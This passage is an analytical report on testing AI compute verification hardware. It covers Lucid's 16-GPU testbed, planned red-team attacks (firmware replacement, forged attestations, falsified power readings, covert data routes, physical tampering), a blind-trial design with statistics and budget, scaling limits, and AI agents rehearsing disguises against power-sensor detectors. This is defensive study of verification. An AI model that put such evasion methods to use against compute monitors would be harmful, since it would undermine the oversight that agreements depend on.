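Lucid plans to have a complete system attacked within 18 months. The testbed is in a government-funded European research institute, which Lucid does not name. The institute runs computer clusters for domestic users and has agreed to let Lucid install equipment among live workloads. The first version uses two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), and tests three claims:

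| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A control board that starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and gives it an identity that auditors can tie to a place |
| How the host uses them | A signed list of declared jobs, compared with power and network measurements |
| Which model is loaded | Signed statements from trusted execution environments |

A separate computer in the cluster compares the evidence with the declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the previous one, so nobody can remove one unnoticed. A programmable network card restricts and measures traffic, but the system does not store its contents.

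Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute decides how to attack it without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. They agree on publication terms before testing starts and will publish failures as well as successes. The planned attacks include replacing firmware, forging signed statements, falsifying power readings, sending data by hidden routes and physically tampering with the servers. This arrangement gives the red team more independence than most in this field have had. It also includes physical attacks, unlike the usual bug bounty.

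Lucid also set its targets in advance:

- estimate computing from power use to within 10% of H100 benchmarks
- detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs
- detect network traffic above approved limits
- fix every flaw that the tests find and rate "high" or "critical"

Announcing targets makes it harder to redefine success later, but these targets are fairly weak. An error of 10% on 16 GPUs equals 1.6 GPUs, enough to hide some work. The targets for location and traffic don't specify a detection rate, so a single success might meet them. The usual severity scale also gives lower scores to flaws that require physical access, so a flaw that a host could easily use might rank as "medium" and stay unfixed.

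*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends taps that nobody can reprogram, because they give an attacker less to work with. It also avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust. Lucid's programmable card and signed statements are more flexible, but they give an attacker more to target. Lucid argues that its kinds of evidence overlap, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. A red team can test this by trying to falsify the power readings, the network measurements and the signed statement for the same job.

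Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000, and that the system can't detect computers that lack its equipment. It expects to measure and limit leaks of secrets but not eliminate them, and it does not consider the system good enough for a treaty.

All of this is the developer's own account of its plans. Amodo writes that Lucid is already operating the testbed, but neither company reports any results in its post. Amodo is also building its own pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, but it mentions no attacks on that pilot in its post.

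### A test programme for 16 GPUs

Lucid's plan already provides for independent attackers and publication. Earlier tests of arms control systems suggest adding a measured detection rate, an estimate of how many flaws the attackers missed, and a published budget. A programme for 16 GPUs could have four stages:

1. **Open design review.** The builder publishes the designs, code and adversary model, and outside experts look for flaws in the reasoning. Experts who read the code of Switzerland's voting system found a flaw that thousands of people attacking the running system did not.
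2. **Attack with full physical access.** Two teams with different sponsors each get five people for twelve weeks. They can open the servers, replace parts and attack the sensors. A neutral organiser plants ten flaws first, and both teams log every failed attack.
3. **Rehearsal.** After the builder has fixed what the teams found, they practise on a spare server and choose the deception most likely to succeed. A real host could do the same, because it could secretly build a replica.
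4. **Blind trial.** Inspectors who know neither the method nor the schedule judge a series of sessions, some honest and some not.

Suppose the declared work is inference only and each session in the blind trial lasts four hours, or 64 GPU-hours. In a dishonest session, the host secretly trains a model using the equivalent of two GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours. The organiser shuffles 59 honest and 59 dishonest orders in sealed envelopes and does not tell the inspectors how many there are of each. At two sessions a day, the trial takes 59 days.

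At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per 8.8 GPU-hours, an honest session would produce about seven false alarms, so the inspectors could not treat every alarm as a violation. They would need a second step, such as demanding the records for the flagged chip and minute and rerunning the work. The trial should test this whole procedure, including what the inspectors do when the records are missing.

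If the inspectors catch all 59 violations, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 5%. If they miss one, the limit rises to 7.8%. Because the teams have already chosen their best deception, the limit applies to the worst case they could find rather than to an average over easy and hard ones. It does not cover a better deception that neither team thought of.

The planted flaws help estimate that risk. Suppose a team finds six of the ten and is equally good at finding real flaws. If the system had a 50% chance of containing a real flaw and the team finds none, that chance falls to 29%. If a second team with the same success rate and independent methods also finds none, it falls to 14%. But ten planted flaws are a small sample. The first team's true success rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, so the chance of a real flaw after its search alone could be from 43% down to 11%.

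If the system cleared all 59 honest sessions, the upper limit on its false accusation rate would likewise be 5%. This is far too high for regular use, since a system that judged every four-hour period for a year could make about 110 false accusations. Honest sessions need no red team, so the organiser could keep running them for the rest of the year. About 2,190 sessions without a false accusation would lower the limit to 0.14%.

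The budget below assumes $150 an hour for specialists, $3 for an hour of GPU time and $300,000 for a spare server:

| Item | Amount of work or equipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two red teams | 600 person-days | $720,000 |
| Three inspectors | 177 person-days | $212,400 |
| Two organisers | 118 person-days | $141,600 |
| Open design review | 50 person-days | $60,000 |
| GPU time for the blind trial | 7,552 GPU-hours | $22,700 |
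| Spare eight-GPU server | 1 | $300,000 |
| Total | | About $1.46 million |

The 2014 test-ban exercise in Jordan cost about $20 million and gave the inspectors one scenario to solve. AI verification is much cheaper to test because the organisers can stage a new violation by running a different program. The red teams account for about half the cost, so a sponsor looking for savings would be tempted to cut them first. Publishing the red teams' person-days with the results would let outsiders see whether the sponsor had done so.

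### From 16 chips to 100,000

Some results would carry over to a large cluster. If 1% of a host's records are false, checking about 299 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the host has ten thousand records or ten billion. A flaw in one server's control board will probably affect every server with the same board.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to scaling. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Reducing that to one a day would require a rate about 270,000 times lower. An 8.8-hour test on one chip can't show whether that is possible, because the rarest causes of false alarms may not occur during the test.

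Small percentages also matter more in large clusters. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10% error in measuring power corresponds to 10,000 chips, enough for a substantial secret project. The host in the trial above misused one-eighth of the computing. A host with 100,000 chips might need only 1% of them, and spreading the work across many chips could make each chip's share harder to detect.

A test on two servers also reveals little about installation problems. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers of this size, and technicians constantly repair and replace parts. An inspector would need to know that every sensor was on the right cable and that nobody had added a cable without a tap. One careful engineer can check this for two servers. For a large site, the organisers would have to test the installers and guards as well, perhaps by secretly miswiring some servers and counting how many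 of them the staff notice.

Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which 16 GPUs can't reproduce. This need for communication may help the inspector, and Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that no group could take part in a larger training run, whatever jobs it declared. But a cheater might redesign the training to need less communication, so somebody would have to test those limits on a much larger cluster.

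Testbeds of this kind provide no evidence about undeclared sites. A host could comply at every declared data centre and train the forbidden model elsewhere, on chips with no sensors or taps. An inspector would have to find such sites by other means, such as intelligence and whistleblowers, which Amodo thinks verification schemes should also use. Testing these methods would require a separate exercise, in which one team hides a data centre's purchases, electricity use and staff, and another tries to find the data centre.

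### AI agents on both sides

AI agents could make red-teaming much cheaper. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic reported early in 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An agent could similarly look for flaws in the code of a network tap, the design files of a control board or the rules for issuing receipts.

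Suppose that one run of an agent costs $100 and has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw. If runs were independent, 299 of them would have a 95% chance of finding it and would cost about $30,000, a twelfth of the cost of one human team in the budget above. But copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the runs would not be independent. A sponsor would learn more from running several different models.

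Power sensors are a good place to start because a single chip can produce over 17,000 five-second recordings a day. An agent could change a disguise, record the result, check whether the detector flagged it, and try again. This would fill the largest gap in Kimpson's study for the price of renting one instrumented chip. Agents are less useful for opening seals or moving sensors, so the physical attack would still need people.

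A cheater can use agents in the same way and keep the results secret. The recordings from both power studies are public, so honest researchers can use them to improve the detectors, but a host can also use them for practice. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that a host trying to stay hidden is at a disadvantage, because one failure can expose it. Agents reduce this disadvantage by letting the host rehearse until failure is rare. Publishing recordings still seems worthwhile while the systems are prototypes, since a state could make its own.

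The host may also have the better agents. In an AI agreement, the host is likely to be a leading AI developer, or the government of a country that has one, and to have models that outsiders can't use. So if a public model fails to defeat the system, that is weak evidence that the host's best model would fail too. Both sides could agree to run their strongest models against the shared design and exchange sealed reports, as with human red teams, but neither could be sure that the other had used its best model.
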